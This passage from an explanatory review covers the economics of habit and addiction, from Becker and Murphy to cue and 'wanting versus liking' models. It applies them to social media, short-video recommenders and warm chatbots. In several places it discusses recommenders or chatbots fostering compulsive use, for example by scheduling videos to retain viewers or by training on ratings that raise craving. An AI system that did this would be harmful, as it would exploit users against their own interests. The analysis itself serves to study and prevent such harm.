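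The result is evidence against the view that present circumstances alone explain which brands people buy. It is also hard to explain by cues alone, because moving house changes the shop, the route and the kitchen. But the packet looks the same everywhere, and it may be the cue that matters. Some migrants may also believe that the familiar brand is better, in which case the effect would reflect belief rather than habit.

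### Paying people to start

Records of people's own choices always leave such doubts. An experimenter can instead change people's behaviour for a while, then stop intervening and measure how much of the change lasts.

*Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009) reports two studies that paid students and tracked their visits to university gyms. In the first, at the University of Chicago, one group of 40 students received $25 to visit the gym once. A second group was offered another $100 for eight further visits over four weeks, and a control group had no gym requirement. In the second study, at the University of California, San Diego, every participant received $175, but the number of required visits was zero, one or eight, depending on the group. Equal payments ruled out extra money, rather than extra visits, as the cause of any change in gym attendance.

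| Average gym visits per week | Before | After the payments ended |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, control | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Chicago, one visit | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Chicago, eight more visits | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| San Diego, control | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| San Diego, one visit | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| San Diego, eight visits | 0.52 | 1.46 |

Paying students for one gym visit had little effect, so the barrier was not simply finding the gym. Paying for eight visits increased attendance only among students who had previously gone less than once a week. In San Diego, students who already went regularly went slightly less, perhaps because payment had weakened their own motivation.

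Charness and Gneezy saw no significant decline in gym attendance after the payments stopped, but they could follow students for only 7 weeks in Chicago and 13 in San Diego because the academic year ended. They calculated that the San Diego effect would take 120 weeks to disappear at its measured rate of decline, but this extrapolates far beyond the 13 weeks they observed. Later gym experiments have mostly found modest lasting effects, and some have found none.

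*Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger experiment on handwashing, with 2,943 households in rural West Bengal. The researchers hid sensors in soap dispensers to record the time of every press. They based the programme on psychologists' account of habit, with the evening meal as the cue, washing as the action, and feedback or a ticket as the reward. Households could exchange the tickets for household goods and prizes for children.

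Their model, however, is an economic one. In it, h is the stock of past washing, b is its lasting benefit, such as better health, σ is the pull of the habit, and x is the effort of washing. A person's enjoyment is (b + σ)h − x on a day when they wash and bh on a day when they do not. A short-sighted person washes when σh exceeds x.

A temporary payment can therefore start a permanent habit. Suppose that x is 1.5, σ is 0.5 and four-fifths of the stock survives each day. The person will wash unpaid once the stock exceeds 3. Four paid days raise it only to 2.95, so the person stops when the payment stops, and the stock decays. Five days raise it to 3.36, and the person keeps washing indefinitely. A threshold like this would explain why eight gym visits had a much larger effect than one.

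The benefit bh is the same whether or not the person washes today, so b does not affect the choice. As with Pollak's smokers, we therefore cannot tell from records of behaviour whether the habit leaves the person better off.

In the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022), households that received tickets and feedback washed their hands at dinnertime 62 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for households with only a soap dispenser. The gap was still 22.5 percentage points in the first month after the tickets stopped, and it averaged 12 points over the next two months. Hussam and colleagues argue that learning doesn't explain this persistence, because families knew how to use soap and those whose children's health improved most were no more likely to keep washing.

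The habit-stock model fits what happened next less well. The gap eventually closed, but the American Economic Association reports that when winter returned, the households that had once received tickets washed nearly twice as much as the others. If washing depended on a single stock, and that stock had decayed until the two groups behaved alike, they should not have differed again months later. A simple explanation is that winter acted as a cue, because the original programme began in that season, when respiratory infections peak. Families may also have learned that soap is most useful in winter. Either way, a model with one decaying number would not have predicted that the gap would return.

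### Did people see the habit coming?

Hussam and colleagues also tested foresight. They told some households the start date of a feedback service about two months in advance, and surveyors circled it on the family's calendar. Other households received the same service without warning. A lottery decided which households were told, so that families would not take the advance notice as a sign that washing was especially valuable.

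Before the service began, households that expected it were 5.2 percentage points more likely to wash their hands at dinnertime than those that did not. In the last three weeks before it began, the difference grew to 8 points, a relative increase of 39 per cent. The researchers concluded that people understood that handwashing was habit-forming and built up their stock of the habit in advance. *Rational Habit Formation* (2022), the published version, keeps this conclusion.

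In a parallel test, households that expected their daily tickets to triple washed no more beforehand than those that did not. Hussam and colleagues argue that the tripling itself raised washing by only about 2 percentage points, so there was little to prepare for. This explanation is reasonable, but people with no foresight would have behaved the same way.

Reminders may also explain the positive result. Surveyors reminded the expectant households of the date at each visit, and washing in those households jumped on visit days and then fell back almost as sharply. Reminders would produce that pattern even if nobody was thinking about habits, although they explain less easily why the gap widened as the date approached. The behavior of the Chicago and San Diego students also provides little support for foresight, since many left their paid visits until late in the month. The evidence that people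 anticipate their habits is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they form them.

### How much a model can borrow

The migrant study and the two experiments found that past behaviour can keep affecting choices after the original reason for it has gone, although they measured very different behaviour and used different methods. The effect lasted for weeks in gym attendance and for much longer in supermarket purchases. A human model that left this out would mispredict people's choices about many ordinary goods.

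In the coffee example, long-run purchases are 4 / (1 − k) cups a week, where k is α / (1 − λ), or 0.6, which happens to equal the average estimate from aggregate data. With the household average of 0.1, the same drinker would settle at about 4.4 cups a week instead of 10. An AI system that used the aggregate average would expect the habit to multiply sales by 2.5, while one that used the household average would expect sales to rise by about a tenth, so they would expect very different returns from creating the habit.

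Neither average describes a particular person. Of the 49 San Diego students who had rarely exercised before making their eight required visits, 26 became regular gym-goers. The habit equations don't identify in advance who will form the habit. A system could find out by varying what it offers each user and tracking which behaviors last, but doing so would create some of the habits it was trying to measure.

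## Is addiction a rational plan or a loss of control?

Many smokers and drinkers pay for help quitting, such as clinics or drugs that make alcohol sickening, while people with a coffee habit rarely do. One explanation is that addicts follow a plan that includes the addiction and may later include quitting. Another is that their choices no longer serve their interests. If the second explanation is right, an AI system that learns what people want from their choices would draw the wrong conclusions about addicts.

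### A stock that harms and tempts

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, by which they meant that the addict follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. At each moment a person gets utility u(y, c, S) from ordinary goods y, the addictive good c and the stock of past use S. The stock grows with use and decays at a rate δ:

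dS/dt = c − δS

The person chooses a path of consumption that maximises lifetime utility, discounted at a rate σ, within a lifetime budget.

Two effects of the stock define a harmful addiction. Tolerance means a larger stock lowers the utility of any given dose. Reinforcement means a larger stock raises the value of taking one more dose. A heavy smoker therefore feels worse than a light smoker but gains more from the next cigarette. The coffee drinker's subtractive habit has both effects.

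Someone who plans ahead also counts the harm that today's dose will do later. The full price of a cigarette is its shop price plus the money value of that harm. A larger stock can raise the full price as well as the appeal of the next dose, so reinforcement alone does not guarantee that past use increases present use. To find out which effect wins, Becker and Murphy used a quadratic utility function. Leaving out ordinary goods and prices, we can write it as

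ac − bS − ½nc² − ½mS² + kcS

where a is the immediate pleasure of the first dose, b is the basic harm from each unit of stock, n is how quickly extra doses lose their appeal, m is how quickly the harm accelerates as the stock grows, and k is the strength of reinforcement. Past use raises present use if

(σ + 2δ)k > m

Economists call this condition adjacent complementarity, and Becker and Murphy define a good as potentially addictive for a person when it holds. The condition is easier to satisfy when the person is impatient (a high σ), because they give future harm less weight, and when the stock decays quickly (a high δ), because the harm fades sooner. For someone who ignores the future completely, any reinforcement is enough. The condition doesn't depend on b, so it also covers beneficial addictions such as jogging, in which the stock raises utility.

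### The point between abstainers and addicts

Imagine someone whose use exactly replaces the stock that decays, and add one unit to that person's stock. The extra unit decays at the rate δ. If it leads the person to consume less than δ extra, the stock drifts back to where it was. If it leads to more than δ extra, the stock keeps growing. The original level is then an unstable steady state, which occurs when

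(σ + 2δ)k > m + nδ(σ + δ)

For example, suppose σ = δ = 0.5, n = 1 and m = 0.6. Past use then raises present use when k exceeds 0.4, and the steady state is unstable when k exceeds about 0.73.

| Reinforcement, k | Extra use caused by one extra unit of stock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.09 | Past use reduces present use |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | A habit forms, and use settles at a steady level |
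| 0.75 | 0.56 | Use moves further and further from the steady level |

Suppose that k is 0.75 and the unstable steady state is a stock of 10. A person with a stock of 11 loses stock at a rate of 5.5 but consumes about 5.56, so the stock rises. A person with a stock of 9 loses 4.5 but consumes about 4.44, so the stock falls. A small difference in their pasts can therefore lead one person to addiction and another to abstinence, even if they have the same tastes, income and foresight.

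If reinforcement weakens at high stocks, the addict's stock eventually stops growing and settles at a second, stable steady state with a higher level of use. Most people then end up using either nothing or a lot. Becker and Murphy thought this described cigarettes and cocaine well and alcohol less well.

The same model offers an explanation for behaviour that looks irrational. A period of stress or peer pressure can push someone past the unstable point and leave them addicted after it ends. When reinforcement is very strong, consumption jumps at the threshold, so someone who decides to quit does best to stop at once, accepting a large loss now for a larger gain later. Binges can occur if there are two stocks, such as an appetite for food that fades quickly and body weight that changes slowly.

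Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because something like a divorce has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without the addictive good. They compared smokers who say they want to quit but cannot with single people who say they want to marry but cannot. In their view, the smokers will quit and the single people will marry once they find a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term losses.

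If this is right, an addict's choices reveal the best plan available to that addict, but not how much harm the addiction has done. Each dose adds to a stock that decays, and the discounted total of that addition is 1/(σ + δ). The choices therefore depend on the pleasure a and the harm b only through a − b/(σ + δ). In the example σ + δ is 1, so a drug with a pleasure of 16 and a harm of 6 produces the same choices as one with a pleasure of 12 and a harm of 2. But if someone else gives a person one unit of stock, through peer pressure for instance, the resulting harm is 4 greater with the first drug than with the second.

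An AI system that learned only from purchases could not distinguish these drugs, so it could not determine how much getting a user addicted would harm them. The drugs differ in how much the user would pay for a treatment that removes the stock. This is Pollak's problem of unconditional preferences, and it arises even for an addict with perfect foresight.

### The test that milk passed

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that smokers who know cigarettes will cost more next year start cutting down now. They expect to smoke less after the price rises, so a large stock of past smoking would be less useful to them. Short-sighted smokers don't cut down until the price changes.

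Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested this with annual cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985. If the stock lasts for one year, the model implies

cₜ = constant + P × cₜ₋₁ + F × cₜ₊₁ − D × pₜ

where p is the price. A positive P indicates a habit, and a positive F indicates foresight. Because the same hidden causes can affect smoking in neighbouring years, they used past and future prices and taxes to isolate the changes in consumption that came from prices. They found that both P and F were positive, and that the long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response.

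Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, extended the data to 1997 and reproduced this pattern, but found it fragile. Smokers could rarely have known next year's price, since states had enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes a year or more in advance. When Gruber and Koszegi allowed each state its own trend, the estimated effect of future prices became smaller than its standard error.

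Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard test for rational addiction to Canadian data on milk, eggs and oranges. All three appeared to be addictive, milk more so than cigarettes.

This can happen even if nobody plans ahead. Suppose that milk consumption each year is 0.9 times last year's plus a random shock. The best linear prediction of one year's consumption from the years before and after gives each a weight of 0.9 / (1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5. Next year's consumption appears to influence this year's only because consumption changes slowly. Using prices to isolate the effect should prevent this, but it works badly if prices also respond to demand. In Auld and Grootendorst's simulations, false positives were likely when consumption was strongly correlated from year to year or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand.

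Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, blamed the equation rather than the theory. They pointed out that infinitely many consumption paths satisfy the equation, and that all but one grow explosively. For the one stable path, they derived an equation that contains next year's price instead of next year's consumption, and estimated it on the same Canadian data.

| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price | Standard error of the price effect |
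|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.77 | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.83 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.75 | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Only cigarettes passed this test. The reply is an improvement because, in its simulations, the new equation did not produce false evidence of foresight from slow change. But the estimate for milk is 1.7 standard errors from zero, a little short of the usual threshold, so the data do not rule out foresight among milk drinkers. The test also still assumes that people know next year's price.

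Gruber and Koszegi tested foresight in a better way, by looking at smoking in the months after a state had enacted a cigarette tax rise but before it took effect. They used American birth records, which cover about 4 million births a year and since 1989 have recorded how much mothers smoke. Mothers smoked less during these months, and the result held when the researchers controlled for state trends.

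Cigarette sales rose before tax increases because people stocked up. In California, sales went from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before a tax increase in January. Treating sales as consumption would have led to the wrong conclusion about smoking.

The birth records are good evidence that some smokers look ahead, although women who have just given birth may not be typical smokers. But Becker and Murphy's theory also requires addicts to carry out the plans they make.

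### Planning to quit tomorrow

Gruber and Koszegi kept Becker and Murphy's account of how addictive goods affect utility but changed how people discount the future. At time t, their smoker maximises

uₜ + β(γuₜ₊₁ + γ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

where γ is an ordinary discount factor and β is an extra discount on everything that happens after the present. When β is less than 1, economists call this present bias. When β is 1, the smoker is consistent over time, as Becker and Murphy assumed.

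Suppose a cigarette gives 10 units of pleasure now and causes 12 units of harm later, with γ = 1 and β = 0.7. Tonight's cigarette is worth 10 − 0.7 × 12, or 1.6, so the smoker lights it. A cigarette next week is worth 0.7 × (10 − 12), or −1.4, so the smoker resolves not to have it. When next week comes, that cigarette is also worth 1.6, so the smoker lights it despite the resolution.

A sophisticated smoker expects this failure, while a naive one doesn't. Expecting it can reduce smoking, because smoking less today would weaken tomorrow's craving, or increase smoking, because someone who expects to give in tomorrow anyway has less reason to hold back today. In the model, a given increase in the stock raises smoking most among naive people and least among consistent ones.

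All three types cut down before an expected price rise if the good is addictive enough, so the cigarette tests cannot distinguish a consistent plan from one the smoker keeps breaking. Gruber and Koszegi acknowledge that their own data cannot either.

They relied instead on other evidence. In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit. This punishment would be useless to consistent planners, who would not smoke the cigarettes they had decided against. Teenagers' forecasts suggest naivety. Of high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who expected to continue. Consistent planners can also make bad forecasts if they don't know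 how hard quitting will be, but it would be surprising if their intentions were such poor predictors of whether they quit.

A present-biased person's choices at the moment of use reveal a ranking that gives the present too much weight by the standard the same person applies in advance. Gruber and Koszegi mainly judged welfare by this long-run standard, which smokers would use to vote on a tax that started tomorrow. Assuming that a cigarette shortens life by seven minutes and that the present-bias factor β is 0.9 over a month, they calculated that the best tax was at least a dollar a pack higher than in the rational model.

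If the government returns the revenue, a small tax makes the smoker better off by the standards of each of their successive selves. Each self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less today and gains from the restraint of later selves. The case for a small tax therefore doesn't depend on which self's preferences count, an advantage that most of the objectives for DR-MDPs lack. Justifying a particular rate, however, does require deciding which preferences count.

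### Choices the addict calls mistakes

In present-bias models, people still choose what they most want at that moment. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) drops this assumption and takes a cue-based approach, which Gao later built on. A familiar place or a small taste of the drug can put the person in a "hot" mode, in which attention narrows to the drug and its high. In the "cold" mode, the person considers all the options, including how using now would affect the chance of entering the hot mode later.

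With a choice of one dose or none, a simplified version of the model is

V(S) = p(S) × [value of using] + (1 − p(S)) × max[value of using, value of abstaining]

where V(S) is expected lifetime utility with a stock S, each value in brackets includes the effect on future utility, and p(S) is the chance of entering the hot mode, which rises with past use. The first term has no maximum because the person uses the drug even if abstaining would be better.

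Bernheim and Rangel support the theory with several facts about addicts. In 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7 per cent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Some addicts describe using a drug as a mistake even while they are using it. Recovering addicts are less likely to give in to a craving if someone reminds them of consequences they already know about. The effect of reminders is the hardest of these facts for Becker and Murphy to explain, because the addict in their model has already taken those consequences into account.

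The evidence from soldiers in Vietnam is more ambiguous. Veterans who had been addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the war relapsed much less than other young male addicts. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that this was because veterans encountered fewer cues at home that they associated with the drug. Becker and Murphy's model could also explain the result, because the end of wartime stress reduced the demand for heroin. Relapse in a familiar place after years of abstinence favours the cue theory, since most of the stock of past consumption should have decayed by then.

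In this theory, only choices in the cold mode reveal what is good for the person. Suppose a drinker in the cold mode would choose to drink on 20 per cent of evenings, but cues trigger the hot mode on half of all evenings, and the drinker always drinks in the hot mode. The drinker will then drink on 60 per cent of evenings. A system that assumed every choice was deliberate would infer that this person prefers to drink most evenings.

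The error also affects which policies work. A higher price deters people in the cold mode but not in the hot mode, where it only makes the mistake more expensive. Bernheim and Rangel found circumstances in which it would be best to subsidise a drug people already use too much, and in which a ban could be better than a tax.

The theory gives a clear standard of welfare, because the person has one set of preferences and sometimes fails to act on them. But an observer has to identify which choices were mistakes, and could misuse the theory by attributing any choice they disapprove of to the hot mode. Statements from the addict, cues recorded before the choice, and purchases of drugs that block a high provide independent evidence of mistakes, but records of drug use alone do not.

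### Wanting more and liking less

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that addiction separates "wanting", the pull that a drug or its cues exert on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure the drug gives. The two usually go together. In their theory, repeated use sensitises brain systems that depend on dopamine, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or fades. In experiments, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine in these systems stopped seeking food but still showed normal facial reactions of pleasure to sweet tastes.

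The person chooses the dose c that maximises wanting, W(c, S), but the enjoyment they get from it is L(c, S), or liking. Only wanting rises with past use. Suppose the money and trouble spent on a dose always amount to 4 units. At first, wanting and liking are both worth 6, so the person gains 2 per dose. Later, wanting has risen to 9 and liking has fallen to 3. The person's choices now suggest a gain of 5 per dose (9 − 4), but they actually lose 1 (3 − 4).

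Bernheim and Rangel's review supports half of this picture in people. For many drugs, the high weakens with long use even as doses increase, and some addicts say they keep using in the hope of recapturing highs they remember. But cocaine can become more pleasurable during a binge. Bernheim and Rangel think fading pleasure contradicts every theory in which past use makes the next dose more valuable.

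Falling pleasure is compatible with Becker and Murphy's account, because a dose that relieves withdrawal can be worth more than the first dose was without producing much of a high. To tell the theories apart, researchers need to measure both how hard a person will work for a dose and how much better off the person feels after taking it than after going without.

If Robinson and Berridge are right, people's choices can be a poor guide to what they enjoy even when they aren't confused. A reward function fitted to those choices would measure wanting (W), and a system that maximised it could make users want the product more while enjoying it less, as in Gausen's reports of people who sought more AI companionship. Asking users how they feel would help, but they may not feel some of the harm from an addiction at the time.

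### Which choices should count?

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge welfare when a person's choices conflict. Roughly, option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The method treats the conditions of a choice, such as its timing or presentation, as separate from the options. A smoker who lights a cigarette tonight but rejects one for next week has therefore made conflicting choices, so the rule does not rank smoking against abstaining.

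An analyst can resolve the conflict by excluding some of the choices, and many people would exclude the one made under temptation. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that others might argue that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Choices alone cannot settle this dispute. The case is stronger for excluding choices a person makes after someone has confused or manipulated them, but an AI system would then need to recognise when it has manipulated someone itself.

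Some user models avoid the problem by assuming that all choices are rational. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) fit equations like Becker and Murphy's to clicks and watch time. Their equations include a term for reinforcement but none for the direct harm from accumulated past consumption.

There is fairly strong evidence that some smokers look ahead, but also that many fail to do what they planned. A consistent plan explains these failures poorly, so it would be risky to treat an addict's use as a measure of what is good for them. The risk is greatest with the heaviest users, who also supply the most data per person to a system that learns from use.

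## Do apps and chatbots form habits or addictions?

App developers can log how long people use a product, but usage time does not show why they keep using it. People may enjoy it, have formed a habit, or repeatedly fail to stop when they meant to. Experiments like those on gym visits and handwashing can help distinguish these explanations.

### Paying people to use social media less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran such an experiment with about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. They define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Participants installed an app that recorded every five seconds which app was open on their Android phones. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants initially spent an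 average of 153 minutes a day on these combined.

A random quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a three-week period. They learned of this three weeks before the period began, and the app kept recording their use for six weeks after the payments stopped.

| Three-week period | Effect of the offer on daily use |
|---|---|
| Offer announced, no payments yet | −5 minutes |
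| Payments in force | −56 minutes |
| First three weeks after payments | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

The 56 minutes were 39 per cent of the control group's use. About a third of that effect persisted into the next period, as we would expect if use builds a habit stock. Allcott and colleagues point out that cues, or online friendships that lapse without attention, could produce the same pattern.

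The waiting period tested whether participants planned ahead. A person who planned as Becker and Murphy's model assumes would cut down early, as a smoker would before an expected rise in cigarette prices. The researchers calculated that participants with full foresight would have cut their use early by about 16 minutes a day. Participants actually cut it by about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period, when preparation should have been strongest.

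Participants' forecasts of the payments' lasting effect were about right, so they knew that use was habit-forming. Yet they took almost no account of this when they picked up the phone. A user's accurate forecast of a habit is therefore poor evidence that the user chose to form it.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Independently of the payments, a random 60 per cent of participants could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not override them immediately. The limits were optional, but 89 per cent set ones tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the final weeks. Their use of the six targets fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, although roughly half of that time went to other apps.

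On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. Becker and Murphy's consistent planner would pay nothing for them. The demand for limits fits Gruber and Koszegi's present-biased smoker, if that smoker expects to give in but underestimates how much. People in the control group underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even just after seeing their recent totals.

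Allcott and colleagues combined the two treatments in a model where people, at the moment of use, act as if each hour were worth more than it seemed in advance. They call this extra value temptation and assume that the limits removed it. They used the payments to measure how strongly use responds to money, then converted the effect of the limits into dollars. They estimated temptation at $1.09 an hour, so a tax of that size would reduce use to what participants would choose in advance.

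With their main estimates, daily use x and the habit stock s follow

xₜ = x₀ + 1.15sₜ

sₜ₊₁ = 0.30(sₜ + xₜ)

where x₀ is what the person would use without any habit and each period lasts three weeks. If use is steady, the stock settles at about 0.43x and adds about 0.49x to demand. Use is then x₀ / (1 − 0.49), so habit almost doubles whatever else drives a person to the phone, including temptation.

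| Predicted minutes a day in the long run | With temptation | Without temptation |
|---|---|---|
| With habit formation | 153 | 105 |
| Without habit formation | 78 | 54 |

The paper's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, comes from the 48 minutes in the top row. Habit accounts for more minutes, but the researchers do not count it as harm by itself, because it may include learning or useful connections.

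Only half of the 48 minutes was measured directly. The other half assumes that the limits reduce use further as people's habits weaken. The effect should therefore have grown during the experiment, but it fell from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to 19 in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that motivation faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. The directly measured figure of 16 per cent is safer, though it would be too low if the limits left some temptation in place.

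Pollak's problem also applies here. The model has a term for the direct effect of the stock on well-being, but the data cannot identify it, so the estimates do not show whether the habit leaves people better off. Surveys provide partial evidence. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from zero.

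### What later work adds

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) review the experiment in *Digital addiction* and stress how much people differ. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They also note that the volunteers took part early in the pandemic, before short-video feeds spread across platforms, and that the surveys walked people through setting their limits. A smaller experiment by Hoong in 2021 also found signs of self-control problems by comparing people's ideal, predicted and actual use. In a later trial, people who left Facebook or Instagram for five weeks improved by about 0.05 standard deviations on a similar well-being index.

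One unfinished analysis could help distinguish between the theories of addiction. The experimenters randomly varied how long people had to wait before extending a limit they had reached, from no wait to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. A two-minute wait would barely matter to someone who discounts everything after today, but an urge triggered by a cue could pass in that time.

These limits were also voluntary. In Gao's cue model, where someone else imposes the cap, a tighter cap can increase deliberate use because it makes the worst possible binge smaller. In his numerical example, lowering the cap from 10 units to 8 increased the amount people chose to consume. A platform that forced limits on its users could therefore get a different result from one that offered them.

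Allcott and colleagues suggest a test for whether a feature such as autoplay is addictive or merely engaging. It is addictive if people choosing in advance would reject it, and engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds of feature increase minutes of use, so a recommender trained only on minutes has no basis for favoring one over the other.

### An addiction equation for short videos

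Xu and colleagues tried to detect addiction without an experiment, from the records that platforms already keep. One dataset holds about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers. The other, from the Chinese platform Kuaishou, covers 1,411 users who saw almost all of the same 3,327 videos. Xu and colleagues fitted the equation

p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where p is the viewer's preference for a video, C is the logarithm of the time spent on it, and T is a stock of earlier viewing. As in Becker and Murphy's quadratic version, a is the appeal of the first dose, b is how quickly extra doses lose their appeal, and w is the strength of reinforcement. They found a positive w in both datasets and concluded that the users showed addictive behaviour. They read a/b as the duration of the addictive phase, which came to 6.7 minutes in the first dataset and 4.9 in the second.

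The stock is too short-lived to support that conclusion. It resets to zero whenever a user stops for more than an hour, and at the chosen decay rate only a tenth of it should survive from one video to the next. The equation can therefore detect momentum within a sitting but not a craving that brings someone back the next day. Someone who felt compelled to open the app every two hours for a single video would have no stock. A person who enjoyed one long evening on the app and never returned could still have a positive w.

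The preference p is also calculated rather than observed. It is the sum of an estimated probability of clicking and the share of the video that the user watched. Time spent watching therefore appears on both sides of the equation, so some of the fit results from how p is defined.

A positive w can also arise because keener users watch longer. Suppose one user usually watches 30 seconds of each video and another usually watches 5, so their stocks settle at about 1.66 and 0.86. Each now watches 20 seconds of a 40-second video. The estimated chance of a click is 0.6 for the keen user and 0.2 for the other, which makes their preference scores 1.1 and 0.7. The equation can explain this gap only by the difference in stocks, so it produces a w of about 0.38, although neither user's tastes have changed. Fitting the equation to each user separately, as Xu and colleagues also did, removes this problem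 but leaves a similar one, because the same person may watch every video for longer and finish more of them on a free evening.

The 6.7 and 4.9 minutes are values of a/b, the point at which more time on a video stops adding value for a viewer with no stock. A viewer whose w is zero also has such a point, so these figures do not measure addiction. Xu and colleagues cite a similar figure of 5.63 minutes as support, but it comes from a study of students watching video lectures.

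Their method found almost no such pattern in shopping data from Taobao, so w may capture something particular to watching videos. The most cautious reading is that people who have just been watching tend to keep watching, which could be due to addiction, habit, mood or a series of good recommendations.

### A simulator built on the equation

Xu and colleagues then used the equation as the reward for training AddictSim, a language model that predicts how long a user will watch the next video. They trained it first on the average user's equation and then on each user's own. Its error in predicting viewing over a session was 11 to 12 per cent lower than with the next best training method.

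In simulations with AddictSim, feeds that mixed in more varied and less popular videos shortened the supposed addictive phase from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w turned negative. No real user saw these feeds. Training rewarded the simulator for behaviour that scored well on the equation, so its reproduction of the addiction curve does not confirm that people follow that curve. Its accuracy on recorded sessions is better evidence, but those sessions do not show how the same people would respond to a different feed.

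The researchers also mention a commercial use, in which a platform finds the point at which viewers tire and schedules videos to retain them without reaching it. A recommender can therefore use the same human model to protect users or to exploit them.

Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulate a different kind of user, who chooses partly by planning and partly by repeating what has paid off before. The value of each action is

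v × planned value + (1 − v) × learned value

where v is the weight on planning. Suppose that experience gives another hour of scrolling a value of 5 and stopping a value of 2, while planning, which includes the after-effects, gives them 1 and 4. The user stops only if v exceeds one half. The recommender in the simulation knows nothing about addiction. It just learns which of four kinds of content brings the best response, and in doing so it can steer the user towards overuse.

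Simulated users that gave more weight to planning did better. But when the researchers hid the route to the healthy state, many more users went wrong, even with equal weight on planning and experience. This model implies that accurate information about consequences should help, whereas the addicts in Bernheim and Rangel's model often know the consequences already.

Bolis and colleagues count a user as addicted whenever the user fails to follow the optimal policy, so a beginner who is still learning also qualifies. They also did not fit their model to human data. The model is still useful for testing a recommender because it can represent a user who acts against their own plan. Xu and colleagues' equation cannot represent such a user because it treats whatever a person watches as a sign of what they prefer.

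### Do people want chatbots more than they like them?

A test of Robinson and Berridge's theory has to measure wanting and liking separately. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that did so. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activations to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics.

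| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended, average over the month | +6.0 |
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People came to like the warm chatbots less and the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of conversations rose in every group, and faster with warmer versions, even as people felt less understood. After a month, the chatbots' warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health, which covered loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

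Of the models of addiction, Robinson and Berridge's fits this pattern best, but the pattern is a mild version of what they describe. The warm chatbots were still more engaging than the cold ones after a month. Sadness at parting is not the same as craving, and it rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Everyone also talked on a fixed schedule, so the trial could not show anyone using a chatbot more than they intended. To measure behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye at the end. About 44 per cent did, but at similar rates for the warm and cold versions.

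Repetition seems to matter. In a parallel study of 1,506 people who had one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later. Kirk and colleagues note that people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The trial also found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more over time while liking it less. Wanting rose for 68 per cent of people and liking fell for 41 per cent, so about 28 per cent would have shown both changes even if the two were unrelated, which is more than the trial found. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

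Moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment and the greatest wish for more, while the warmest version put people off. Developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overestimate how much people will approve of warmth in the long run. Training a system on these ratings could increase demand for companionship even if nobody intended it to.

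### After the trial ends

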